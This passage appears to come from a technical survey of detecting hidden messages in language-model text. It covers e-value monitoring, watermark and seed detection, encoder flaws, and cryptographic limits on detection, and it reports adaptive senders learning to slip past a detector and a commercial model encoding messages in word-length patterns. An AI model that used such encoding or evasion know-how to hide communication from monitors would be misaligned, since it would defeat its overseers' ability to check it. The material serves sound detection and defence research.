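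The likelihood ratio is one such gamble. In the three-colour example, honest sampling multiplies the ratio by an average of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1, which is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that stopping when the ratio reaches 1/α is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s without its lower limit for accepting the null hypothesis. With a cutoff of one million, the checker catches the three-colour encoder after about 490 tokens on average. A checker who applied this rule to a million honest accounts would expect at most one false alarm in total, however long the monitoring lasted.

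A checker who doesn't know the encoder's probabilities can learn how to bet from the earlier data. Su and colleagues did this for watermarks, using one number per token that is uniform between 0 and 1 if the text has no watermark. They note that the method applies to other sequential tests where the distribution of honest data is known, which would include the uniform numbers from the probability integral transform. Before each new number, the checker chooses a curve that has an average height of 1 and is higher where numbers seem too common. The checker then multiplies the winnings by the curve's height at the new number.

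In experiments with a small language model, Su and colleagues checked for a watermark after every token. The false-positive rate of ordinary tests rose quickly, but that of the e-processes stayed within its limit. The best all-round e-process averaged two betting strategies and had roughly the same power as the ordinary tests, and sometimes more. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) uses the same stopping rule to monitor text during generation.

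However, continuous checking is usually less likely to detect a real effect by a given sample size than a single test planned for that size. In the reading-app simulation, when the app had a small real effect, an e-process detected it in 48 percent of studies by 400 pupils per group. A test planned for that number would have detected it in about 81 percent. By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-process had detected the effect in 92 percent of studies. Its false-positive rate was about 2 percent, below the permitted 5 percent.

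*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) covers a related task, spotting answers that are going wrong while the model is still writing them. The monitor can set its alarm level from a sample of past answers instead of 1/α. This makes it more sensitive, but the limit on false alarms then holds only with high probability, because the sample might be unrepresentative.

E-values are also easy to combine. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is a valid e-value, even if the tests are related. A checker could run 15 tests continuously and watch only the average of their e-values. With a false-positive limit of 1 percent, that average must reach 100 to raise an alarm, so a single test would need an e-value of about 1,500 if the other 14 e-values were near zero.

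### What happens when rewriting depends on a detector

The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged answer. Accusing a user requires strong evidence, while rewriting the answer in different words may destroy a hidden message with little harm to an honest user. *STEGOGUARD-LM* tests how well rewriting works when a detector decides which answers to rewrite.

The researchers started with 160 clean responses from two models with about 7 billion parameters each and hid messages in them in three ways. Rank encoding chose each token from the model's eight most likely options and carried one bit per token. Synonym encoding swapped words using a shared list, such as "important" for "crucial", and carried only one to four bits per response. The third method inserted invisible characters and served as an easy comparison. All three methods worked on 104 of the responses, so the main test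 set had 104 clean texts and 312 with messages.

The detector was a trained classifier, not a randomness test. It had access only to the prompt and the response, and used 17 features, such as the probability that two other language models assigned to the words. A separate scanner looked for invisible characters. The researchers tried one detector setting meant to flag about 1 percent of clean responses and a more sensitive one that balanced missed messages against false alarms. A small language model rewrote the flagged texts, and a simple filter removed any invisible characters. The table shows how many complete messages each policy stopped and how many clean responses it altered, out of 104 in each row.

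| | Always applied | Sensitive detector | Detector set for few false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-encoded messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym-encoded messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean responses altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Rewriting every response destroyed almost all the synonym-encoded messages. When only flagged responses were rewritten and the detector was set for few false alarms, just one message was stopped, because the detector missed the rest. A swapped word or two in a response of 64 or 256 tokens leaves very little statistical evidence. Rank encoding changed every token and sometimes produced obvious oddities, such as "pro Crastination", which probably made it easier to detect.

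The sensitive setting stopped 72 of the 104 synonym-encoded messages but altered about a third of the clean responses. At that rate, a service producing a million clean responses would rewrite more than 330,000 of them unnecessarily. The stricter setting altered one of 104 clean responses, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 5 percent. The test set also contained three encoded texts for every clean one, so the overall accuracy scores are a poor guide to accuracy on real traffic, where hidden messages would be rare.

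In a smaller experiment, the sender could adapt. The researchers used 48 of the responses to replay four rounds against the sensitive detector. After each round, the sender learned whether the complete message had got through. One kind of sender never changed its method, another tried variations of the same method, and a third switched between rank and synonym encoding after a failure.

In the first round, each kind of sender delivered 10 bits in total. In the last round, senders that switched methods delivered 19 bits, those that tried variations delivered 12, and those that never changed delivered 10. When the rewriting was partly random, senders that switched delivered 20 bits, so randomness gave no clear advantage. Every message that got through used synonyms. Much of the gain came from senders that started with rank encoding, failed, and moved to synonyms, which the detector was worse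 at finding.

The gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Switching did better than never changing for only six of the 48 responses and made no difference for the other 42. The p-value was 0.03 before correction and 0.13 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across 27 comparisons of delivered bits. The senders had few options, since 28 of the 48 responses allowed only one version of the synonym encoding. Most of the detector's component models were also trained on the same clean responses, so the results may not carry over to new text.

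## Is detection easier when the hiding scheme is known?

Detection is usually much easier when the checker knows the hiding scheme, because the checker can test for the specific trace that scheme leaves. Researchers have built such tests for watermarks, for messages hidden in short seeds, and for encoders whose software doesn't fully match its mathematical design. Each test relies on assumptions about how the scheme works and what output looks like without a hidden message. If those assumptions are wrong, the test can miss a message or flag text that has none.

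### Detecting a watermark without the key

Watermarks are a good test case because their designers often publish the algorithm and keep only the key secret. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues developed tests for three families of watermark. The tester can only send prompts to a service and read its answers, and does not know the key, the model's probabilities or its temperature.

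For each new token, a Red-Green watermark uses only the key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logit of every green token. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, a δ of 2 raises that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.88 at temperature 1.

Gloaguen and colleagues therefore looked for a preference that depends on the most recent tokens but not on earlier ones. They asked the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. Each sentence began with one of ten short phrases, such as "I bought", and ended with one of nine digits, repeated enough times to fill the part of the text the watermark uses. They collected 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations and estimated how often the model gave its most common answer.

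An ordinary model may name a fruit more often after some phrases than others, but the digit should make little difference. With a watermark, one digit may put the fruit in the green part and make it more common after all ten phrases, while another may make it rarer. For each digit, the tester counts the phrases after which the fruit was unusually common and the phrases after which it was unusually rare, and keeps the larger count. The test statistic is the gap between the highest and lowest of these counts across the nine digits. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the 90 estimates 10,000 times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the original one.

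A Fixed-Sampling watermark does not change the probabilities. The provider keeps a secret list of random numbers, starts each answer at a random place in the list, and uses the numbers in order to pick the tokens. A single answer looks like ordinary sampling. But two answers to the same prompt are identical if they start at the same place, so the model can give only as many different answers as the list has entries. With k entries, the expected number of different answers to n identical prompts is

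k (1 − (1 − 1/k)^n)

Gloaguen and colleagues used the prompt "This is the story of" and collected 1,000 answers of 50 tokens each. An ordinary model should give 1,000 different answers. A hiding scheme with a list of 256 entries would give about 251 different answers, and one with a list of 2,048 would give about 791. The tester compares the growing count of different answers with the count expected from an ordinary model, using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be larger than another.

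A Cache-Augmented watermark influences a choice only the first time the preceding tokens occur. The provider caches recent contexts and samples normally when one appears again. This is meant to keep the output distribution close to the model's own, but it also lets a tester see the model with and without the watermark.

The tester asks the model to repeat a long random string and then choose between two fruits. After one query the context is in the cache, so the next 75 answers show how often the model normally picks each fruit. The tester then asks another 75 times with an empty cache, which requires waiting for the cache to clear, flooding it with other queries or switching accounts. Fisher's exact test compares the two sets of answers. In a variant called δ-reweight, a model that normally names each fruit half the time would name the same one every time with an empty cache.

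Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open models and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows the median p-values of the matching test for three of the models.

| Watermark | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Green, four versions | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 to 0.020 |
| Fixed-Sampling, 256 entries | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹²² | 4.5 × 10⁻¹²⁵ |
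| Fixed-Sampling, 2,048 entries | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Cache-Augmented, DiPmark with α = 0.3 | 0.0002 | 0.018 | 0.0015 |
| Cache-Augmented, γ-reweight | 0.0021 | 0.0053 | 0.0044 |
| Cache-Augmented, δ-reweight | 5.6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻³² | 5.8 × 10⁻²⁸ |

When these models had no watermark, or one from another family, the median p-values were all 0.12 or higher. The weakest detections were of two Red-Green versions on Llama 2 70B (median 0.020) and DiPmark on Llama 2 13B (median 0.018). Half of the runs had p-values above these medians, so some may have been above the usual 0.05 cutoff for detection.

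The tests were also cheap. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o, the researchers put the average cost below $3 for the Red-Green test, 30 cents for the Fixed-Sampling test and 10 cents for the cache test. They also used the number of repeats in the same answers to estimate the length of the watermark's list, getting 256 to 259 for a list of 256 entries and 1,831 to 2,107 for one of 2,048. A provider can use a longer list to make repeats rarer, but this weakens the watermark.

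They then tested three commercial models.

| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Green | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Fixed-Sampling | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
| Cache-Augmented | 0.51 | 0.135 | 0.478 |

These p-values are not evidence of a watermark, but they do not rule one out, because a provider could use a scheme outside the three families. The cache test also assumed that all users shared one cache and that it cleared after 1,000 seconds. The companies have since replaced all three models, so the results do not show whether current services use watermarks. Google DeepMind released a watermark, SynthID-Text, after the first version of the paper, and Gloaguen and colleagues report that their approach works on it too.

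The tests work only if the watermark is present in the answers to the tester's own prompts. A provider has good reason to watermark every answer, but a covert sender can hide messages in only a few chosen ones. An outsider who queried the model repeatedly would then find nothing.

### Trying every seed

A sender who uses the seed as the payload leaves the sampler unchanged, but a short seed limits the number of possible messages. In *Steganography Without Modification*, Mächtle and colleagues studied llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers and uses inverse transform sampling. They used 32-bit seeds, and the roughly 4.3 billion possible values are few enough to try them all.

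The checker first finds each token's stretch of the line from 0 to 1, as for the probability integral transform. For every possible seed, the checker then computes the draws that the generator would have produced and counts how many land in the right stretch. This is the seed's hit count:

H(s) = Σ [l_i ≤ u_i(s) < h_i]

Here u_i(s) is the draw for token i under seed s, and l_i and h_i are the ends of the token's stretch. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

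If the checker has the prompt and the exact settings, the true seed matches every token, while a wrong seed matches only by chance. For example, if "blue" had a probability of 0.3, a wrong seed matches it about 30 percent of the time. The chance that a wrong seed matches every token is therefore the product of the tokens' probabilities, which is the probability of the text. With the three colours, each token typically eliminates about 64 percent of the remaining wrong seeds. Of 4.3 billion wrong seeds, typically about one would remain after 22 tokens, and almost certainly none after 30. Ordinary text requires more tokens because nearly every seed matches the predictable ones.

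Mächtle and colleagues tested this on 125 answers of up to 500 tokens from each of six models. They knew the prompts and found the correct seed for 84.5 percent of the answers. Successful searches took an average of 34 seconds on one graphics processor. For some combinations of model and text type, 300 tokens were enough to find every seed. The results depended strongly on the type of text. The last column of the table, measured on a similar set of answers, shows how many tokens had only one realistic option.

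| Type of text | Seeds found | Tokens with only one realistic option |
|---|---|---|
| News in English | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| News in German | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| Stories | 92.7% | 3.9% |
| Answers to medical questions | 80.0% | 8.1% |
| Program code | 56.7% | 24.4% |

In 44 of the 116 failures, the search ran out of time because the text could be split into tokens in too many ways. In the other 72, the search finished without narrowing the candidates to a single seed, usually because too few tokens gave any information.

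Without the prompt, the checker can run the model with an empty one, though the probabilities will be slightly wrong. On average, about two thirds of each token's true stretch still overlapped with the reconstructed one, so the true seed should score a hit about two thirds of the time. If a wrong seed scores a hit 40 percent of the time, then in a text of 100 tokens the true seed would have about 67 hits, but the highest-scoring of the 4.3 billion wrong seeds would have about 70. In a text of 700 tokens, the true seed would have about 470 hits and the highest-scoring wrong seed only about 360.

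In the experiments at a temperature of 1.1, the search almost never found the seed from 100 tokens, but for most combinations of model and text type it found every seed from 600 to 800 tokens. Each search took about 12 seconds. Code was again the exception, and for two of the models, the search never found the seed when the text was code. Prompts that GPT-4o reconstructed from the text worked no better than an empty prompt.

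The method's success depends heavily on the sampler's settings. In a smaller search without the prompt, Mächtle and colleagues found 66 to 74 percent of the seeds at a temperature of 1.1, 42 to 46 percent at 0.7 and none at 0.1, where almost every token is predictable. Discarding unlikely tokens can also put the random draws out of step with the tokens, because llama.cpp may not use a random number when only one token is left. Only a checker with the prompt can see where this happens.

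Longer seeds are a more basic obstacle. Trying all 32-bit seeds takes 12 seconds, so trying all 64-bit seeds on the same processor would take about 1,600 years. Mächtle and colleagues leave longer seeds to future work and suggest that a cleverer search might avoid trying every seed.

Finding a seed does not show that anyone sent a message, because every honest answer from such a program also has a seed, which the search finds just as easily. A sender who encrypts the payload first gets 32 bits that look random. If the program normally chooses its seeds at random, encrypted payloads and honest seeds have the same distribution, and no test can tell them apart.

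The seeds help a checker detect messages only if the sender is careless or seeds without messages follow a pattern. A careless sender might fill a 32-bit seed with four unencrypted letters, each of which starts with a 0 in the usual ASCII code. A random seed has a 0 in all four of those places with probability 1 in 16, so the chance of five such seeds in a row is about one in a million. A checker could also collect the seeds of thousands of answers and run an ordinary test battery on them. If a service normally uses the same seed for every answer, a single random-looking seed would be suspicious.

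A successful search is also evidence that the sampler worked normally. An encoder that replaced the sampler's draws would almost never produce a long text that fits one of the 4.3 billion seeds. A failed search is much weaker evidence of an encoder, because the researchers could not identify the seed for 15.5 percent of ordinary answers even when they had the prompt. An operator who recorded the seed does not have to search for it.

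### Traces of flawed encoders

Some encoders come with a mathematical proof that nobody can distinguish their output from text with no hidden message. The proof applies to an ideal procedure, and the software may depart from it in ways that a test designed for that encoder can detect. Known faults include distorted token probabilities, reused randomness and limited numerical precision.

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) shows how severely an older kind of encoder, which is not claimed to be perfectly secure, can distort a model's probabilities. After the words "infection with Escherichia", a language model gives "coli" a probability of 99.5 percent and "species" 0.3 percent. An encoder based on Huffman coding, which assigns each candidate token its own string of bits, would write "coli" only half the time and "species" a quarter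 of the time. This token provides about 2.8 bits of evidence on average, nearly 70 times as much as a token from the three-colour encoder. An encoder that changes how often predictable tokens appear can therefore be detected quickly. The encoder in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) also ignores how predictable a token is, which makes its texts less probable than the ones they hide.

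Range coding distorts the probabilities much less. It treats the payload as a whole number and gives each token a share of the possible numbers. In Yan and Murawaki's example, a token with a probability of 0.65 gets 42,599 of 65,536 numbers, which makes its actual probability 0.650009. No checker would detect this difference. But the range of numbers shrinks with every token. When only ten numbers are left, the same token must get six or seven of them, so its probability becomes 0.6 or 0.7. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets either none, so it cannot appear, or one, which makes it ten times too likely.

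Honest draws are independent, but an encoder that lets the same random bits influence more than one choice can leave a pattern across tokens. In an extreme case, it would use the draw of 0.63 that picked "blue" to pick the next token too. Each uniform number would look normal on its own, but neighbouring numbers would be too similar, which a serial test on pairs could detect. Yan and Murawaki warn that encrypting the payload does not solve this problem if its bits are the only source of randomness. An encoder with no other randomness would also write the same text whenever it received the same prompt and payload, so a checker could look for repeated answers, as with Fixed-Sampling watermarks.

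Researchers disagree about which encoders have these faults. Yan and colleagues say the ADG encoder aims for a provably perfect match with the model's distribution. ADG sorts tokens into groups that should be equally likely, but Yan and Murawaki say this does not strictly preserve the original probabilities. They also say that Meteor, an encoder published in 2021 with a security proof, inevitably distorts the distribution, whereas Fleshman (2026), in *STEALTH*, counts it among the provably secure schemes.

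General-purpose detectors failed once the known faults were fixed. Yan and Murawaki corrected both problems in range coding and trained two classifiers to recognise the resulting texts. The classifiers were right 47.8 to 50.6 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and human judges did about the same.

### Too few or too many rare words

Limited precision mainly affects the rarest tokens. If an encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 into 4,096 steps, which takes 12 bits, a token with a probability of one in a million needs a share much narrower than one step. Rounding can remove the token or give it a whole step, and a whole step makes it about 240 times too likely.

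In 2026 Cao, Wang and Hu proposed a test for missing rare tokens, an effect they call low-probability vanishing. The checker needs the model's probabilities. At each position, they add up the probabilities of all tokens below a very low threshold. The total of these sums over the whole text is the number of such tokens expected from honest sampling. The checker compares this with the actual number and expresses the difference in standard deviations.

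Fleshman ran the test on comments that three models wrote about news articles. The honest samples contained about 880,000 tokens for each sampling method. The encoder used arithmetic coding, which is closely related to range coding, at three levels of precision. In the table, positive numbers mean too few rare tokens and negative numbers mean too many. Honest output should usually score between −2 and 2.

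| Source of the text | Below 1 in 65,536 | Below 1 in 17 million | Below 1 in 4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, exponential sampling | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Honest, PyTorch's standard sampling | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Encoder with 32-bit precision | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Encoder with 16-bit precision | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Encoder with 12-bit precision | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

The test clearly detected the 12-bit encoder at every threshold and the 16-bit encoder at the lowest one. Both wrote too many rare tokens, although Cao, Wang and Hu had designed the test to find too few. Rounding up is a likely explanation. The result for the 32-bit encoder is borderline, since a value of −2.1 could easily occur by chance when three thresholds are tested. On one of the models, the tokens that 32-bit coding could never produce had a combined probability of 1.7 in a million, so a checker would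 need about 600,000 tokens of text to expect one to be missing.

The test also flagged ordinary PyTorch sampling with no hidden message. PyTorch adds up the probabilities with limited precision when it samples, which makes the rarest tokens slightly too rare. This shortage is exactly the sign the test was designed to find, and it was clearer than any trace of the 32-bit encoder. A checker should therefore compare suspicious text with message-free output from the same software, not with the model's ideal probabilities.

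The lowest threshold, one in 4.3 billion, is useful only for detecting an excess of tokens below it. Honest sampling should produce fewer than two such tokens in the whole collection, so even if none appeared, the result would be only 1.3. At the middle threshold, honest sampling should produce about 74, and if none appeared, the result would be 8.6.

Fleshman also trained detectors that did not look for any particular fault. The strongest text-only detector, based on the language model RoBERTa, had an AUC of 0.515 to 0.585 for single comments from the 12-bit encoder. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random encoded text a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. Detectors that also used the sender's model to compute each token's probability, rank and uniform number scored up to 0.67. These scores are not directly comparable with the results of the test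 for rare tokens, because they are for single comments and that test pools the whole collection.

The end of a text can also reveal that it contains a hidden message. Fleshman points out that arithmetic coding, Meteor and several other encoders stop when the payload runs out rather than where the model would have stopped. A checker with the model's probabilities can see how likely the model was to end the text there.

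### Messages in an unexpected form

A checker that knows the encoding rule may still miss a message if the sender applied the rule in an unexpected way. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models a private message, an ordinary writing task and one of six encoding rules, such as converting the message to binary. They then tested whether a program could extract the message from each of the 7,200 responses.

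The original program, using the binary rule, found no strings of zeros and ones in the 400 responses from Gemini-3.5-Flash, but when the researchers gave the model its own responses, it recovered the message from 331 of them. Some responses encoded each bit in a word's length, with an even length for 0 and an odd length for 1. For example, words of 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters stand for 01110011, the code for the letter "s". In others, the bit depended on whether a word began with a letter from the first or second half of the alphabet.

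Tailor and colleagues added six procedures to look for such patterns and found 706 messages in forms not covered by the rules, 675 of them from Gemini-3.5-Flash. The same procedures found no match in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, so chance matches probably occur in fewer than one in 500 texts.

However, the program searched for a known message. A checker who does not know the message has to judge whether each extracted string is meaningful, which creates many more chances for a false alarm. The researchers also found some of the forms by studying the responses first, and they treat the results from the added procedures as exploratory. A text with no match may still contain the message in a form that nobody has thought to check. A match shows that the message can be extracted from the text, but Tailor and colleagues note that it does not prove the model encoded it on purpose.

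## Why can no fixed battery catch every encoder?

A sender who knows the tests in any fixed battery can design an encoder that passes all of them. A checker who knows that encoder can then design a new test that detects it, as long as the encoder changes the distribution of the model's output, so the advantage lies with whoever moves second. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a single encoder can even pass every test that a computer could run in a reasonable time, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

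### A test for every encoder, an encoder for every battery

The test matched to a particular encoder is the likelihood ratio test. Given enough output, it detects any difference between the encoder's distribution and the honest one, but computing the ratio requires the encoder's exact distribution, which may depend on a secret.

Every fixed battery misses some encoder, as a counting argument shows. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a secret list of about a million (2²⁰) honest answers to a prompt, picked at random, with each answer standing for a different 20-bit message. Each test in the battery flags some share of all honest answers, and it will flag nearly the same share of a large random sample. With 15 tests, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, gives a better than 99 percent chance that every test's rate on the list is within 0.2 percentage points of its normal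 false-positive rate. The battery then has almost no power to detect the sender's messages.

Adding tests hardly helps the checker. With the same probability, a list of about 87 million answers would pass every test whose program fits in 1,000 bits, and there are more than 10³⁰⁰ such programs.

Yet the list greatly distorts the distribution, since the encoder never sends any of the other answers the model could give. Anyone with the list can detect a message by checking whether the answer is on it. That test is not among the 10³⁰⁰ because a program containing the list would be far longer than 1,000 bits. Comparing answers with each other would also start to reveal repeats after about a thousand messages from the shorter list, but a battery that examines one answer at a time does not make that comparison.

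This sender is protected by a secret that the tests do not depend on. A shared list is impractical for long messages, but a cipher can serve the same purpose with a short key.

### Public, secret and varied tests

A sender who knows the battery can run it on each output before sending and hold back anything that fails. The sender can also adjust the encoder until its outputs pass, as Korzhik and colleagues did with images.

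Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, explains that a generator is easier to design when the designer knows which fixed test it must pass, because the generator may then use more computing time than the test. The designer of a general-purpose generator has to fix it before anyone chooses the test, and the test may use more computing time than the generator.

Holding back failures can leave a trace. At a threshold of 0.01, a test should flag about 10 of every 1,000 honest answers, and 1,000 honest answers would all pass only about once in 23,000 tries. Shen (2020), in *Randomness Tests*, makes a related criticism of NIST's manual, which describes a p-value of 1 as a sign of perfect randomness, although a value of almost exactly 1 is about as unusual as one of almost exactly 0. A checker can add a count of failures to the battery, but the larger battery is still fixed, and a sender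 who knows about the count can let the right number of failures through.

Keeping the tests secret prevents a sender from trying out messages against them in advance, but each verdict reveals something about the tests. Researchers worked out the unpublished rules of China's firewall by observing what it blocked, and some senders in the STEGOGUARD-LM experiment used the detector's verdicts to find a method that it usually missed.

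Varying the tests makes rehearsal less reliable. Suppose only one of 20 tests can detect an encoder, and the checker runs one test, chosen at random, on each answer. The sender has a 5 percent chance of being caught on each answer, and about a 90 percent chance of being caught at least once in 45 answers. But if the sender knows all 20 tests and passes them all, the random choice makes no difference.

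A checker can also store answers and test them years later with methods that did not exist when the sender wrote them, so the sender could not test its encoding against them in advance. The checker must choose each new test without looking at the stored answers, or correct the result statistically for having looked. Shen gives the example of a run of 85 coin flips. After seeing the result, anyone can define a test that rejects exactly that sequence, which had a probability of only 2⁻⁸⁵, but this proves nothing about the coin.

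A pattern can be simple enough to count as evidence even if nobody predicted it. Shen's example is a book of random digits that turns out to contain only zeros. Algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a program can describe an object, suggests a way to correct for choosing the test after seeing the data. If describing the test takes n bits, the checker multiplies the p-value by about 2ⁿ, because roughly that many tests are at least as simple. For a 20-bit description, a p-value of one in a billion becomes about one in a thousand.

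A checker who keeps tests secret, varies them or adds new ones later therefore regains some power to detect an encoder tuned to pass particular tests. These measures don't help against the random list, because its owners chose it without reference to any test. The list will almost certainly pass even a secret or later test, unless that test uses information about the list.

### Two definitions of security

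Cachin's definition limits how far the encoder's distribution may be from the honest one. If P_C is the cover distribution and P_S is the distribution of outputs with messages, a scheme is ε-secure when

D(P_C‖P_S) ≤ ε

and perfectly secure when the divergence is zero. The limit applies to any test because processing data cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. For a test with false-positive rate α and power π, it follows that

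α log₂ (α/π) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α)/(1 − π)) ≤ ε

Suppose ε is 0.01 bits for a whole answer. A test that flags 1 percent of answers without messages can then flag at most 2.7 percent of answers with them, whatever its design or running time. But the divergence of independent answers adds up, so a thousand of them can have a total divergence of 10 bits, which may be enough for reliable detection. A sender who keeps sending messages indefinitely is protected only if the divergence is zero.

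This definition makes no allowance for the difficulty of carrying out a test. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proposed one that does. The journal version of 2009, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, describes it as a game. The warden receives access to a source that is either the encoder or the honest channel. The warden may choose the messages to hide, and asks for as many outputs as time allows. If the source is the encoder, it hides those messages. If it is the honest channel, it ignores them and returns ordinary outputs of the same length. The warden then guesses which source it is. The warden's advantage is

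|Pr[guess "encoder" | encoder] − Pr[guess "encoder" | honest]|

which is the power of the warden's test minus its false-positive rate. A warden with a power of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent has an advantage of 0.89, and one who guesses at random has an advantage of zero. The scheme is secure if every efficient warden has a negligible advantage, meaning one that falls faster than any fixed power of the key length as the key gets longer.

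In this game, the warden knows the method, the cover distribution and the history of the conversation, and lacks only the key. A proof of security in this game therefore holds even if the checker knows the hiding scheme.

*Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) applies the same idea to chatbots. The examiner may send any prompts and choose each one based on earlier answers. The scheme is undetectable if no efficient examiner without the key can tell the altered model from the original. A scheme that meets this definition would not be exposed by queries like those that revealed watermarks through repeated answers.

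### Why a detector would break the cipher

The central argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Without the key, no efficient test can tell encrypted bits from fair coin flips.
2. An honest sampler turns random bits into text according to the model's probabilities.
3. If encrypted bits replace the random ones in the same process, no efficient test can tell the resulting text from honest text.

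The conclusion follows because a test that could tell the difference would also break the cipher. Suppose a test flags 90 percent of texts with hidden messages and 1 percent of texts without them. An attacker who has a string of bits of unknown origin can run the sampler on them and apply the test to the resulting text. The test will flag the text 90 percent of the time if the bits are encrypted, but only 1 percent of the time if they are coin flips. The attacker can therefore tell encrypted bits from coin flips, which contradicts the first premise. The attack takes only a little longer than the test, because the only extra work is generating the text.

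Hopper and colleagues prove such a theorem for a scheme that uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A warden's advantage against their scheme is no greater than the best advantage an attacker could achieve against the function in slightly more time.

They also prove the converse, that secure steganography requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If honest communication can be sampled, secure hiding is therefore possible if and only if one-way functions exist. An efficient battery that caught every encoder would show that they don't exist, which would also make ordinary encryption with short keys impossible.

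A test that detects the hidden message may still exist but be too slow to use. With a 128-bit key, a given message can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different texts. These texts form a list like the one in the counting argument, but the parties need to share only the key. A checker could try every key and look for a meaningful message. At a billion billion keys per second, that would take about ten trillion years.

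### Yao's theorem

The argument depends on bits that pass every efficient test, but nobody can check every test. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved that one kind of test is enough. If no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of a sequence from the earlier ones noticeably better than guessing, the sequence passes every efficient test.

Lynn's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a test flags 1 percent of random 1,000-bit sequences but 51 percent of those from a generator, a gap of 0.5. Now imagine a series of mixed sequences. The first is entirely random, the second has one generated bit followed by 999 random ones, the third has two generated bits, and so on until all 1,000 bits come from the generator. The gap of 0.5 builds up over 1,000 steps, so at least one step must account for 0.0005 or more. The two mixtures at that step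 differ only in whether one bit is generated or random, so an attacker can use the test to predict that bit correctly at least 50.05 percent of the time.

The proof also works for text. Any efficient test that detects an encoder must, at some position, let the checker distinguish the encoder's next token from the model's slightly better than chance. If the checker can't predict the encoder's choices any better than the model's own probabilities allow, no efficient test can detect the encoder.

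Standard batteries do not test for this, so the predictable generators that Saarinen criticised could pass them. *A simple unpredictable pseudo random number generator* (1986) had already warned that "the usual statistical tests do not capture enough".

Under Yao's theorem, next-bit prediction is universal only as a class of tests that contains every efficient prediction algorithm. The theorem does not supply a detector, because a checker still has to find the algorithm in that class that works. For encrypted bits, this requires cryptanalysis.

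### When the divergence is exactly zero

In 2023 Schroeder de Witt and colleagues described perfectly secure steganography in terms of couplings. A coupling is a joint distribution of two random quantities that preserves the distribution of each. Here the quantities are the encrypted message, in which all bit strings are equally likely, and the text, which follows the model's probabilities. A scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it comes from such a coupling. The message and the text are linked, but the text on its own has the same distribution as honest text, so no test can do better than guessing, even with unlimited text and computing power.

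This guarantee requires the encrypted bits to be truly uniform, which generally takes a random key that is as long as the message and that the parties use only once. With an ordinary cipher and a short key, the bits only look uniform, so the divergence is not exactly zero and the guarantee again holds only against efficient tests.

Several schemes now claim this property. In their survey, Yan and colleagues compare six that have security proofs and find that four keep the model's distribution exactly at every step: iMEC (by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues), Discop, SparSamp and the corrected range coding of Yan and Murawaki, who both also worked on the survey. The two older schemes, ADG and Meteor, do not. Later work has tended to do the same with less computation.

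### Where the premises can fail

The sender needs exact access to the cover distribution. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their constructions and warn that their proofs hold only if the source of honest samples is perfect. For example, a person asked to write many independent versions of the same letter would not manage to make them independent, and a real warden could exploit the dependence between them.

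Hiding is also slow when the sender doesn't know the probabilities. Hopper and colleagues prove that a scheme that works with any kind of cover and uses only t samples of honest output can hide no more than about log₂ t bits at a time. Hiding 20 bits at once takes about a million samples. A sender with a copy of a language model knows the probabilities and so avoids this limit.

Small errors in the probabilities still matter over long texts. Gaure, Koffas and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with Llama 2 7B in *L² · M = C² Large Language Models Are Covert Channels*. Their encoder only approximated the model's probabilities, and a closer match left room for fewer hidden bits. Their test used the model and its settings to compare each chosen token's surprise, −log p, with the average surprise expected at that position. Over a text with no hidden message, the differences should average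 about zero.

With about a million tokens, the test's p-values looked reasonably uniform only once the payload fell below 0.5 bits per token, and even at 0.46 they were slightly off. The model's choices contained about 1.15 bits of entropy per token, so the sender had to give up more than half the theoretical capacity to avoid this one test. As a rough rule, the error in the probabilities has to stay below 1/√N for a text of N tokens, which is one in a thousand for a million tokens. Gaure and colleagues consider their test conservative, since a real checker might not know the model or its settings.

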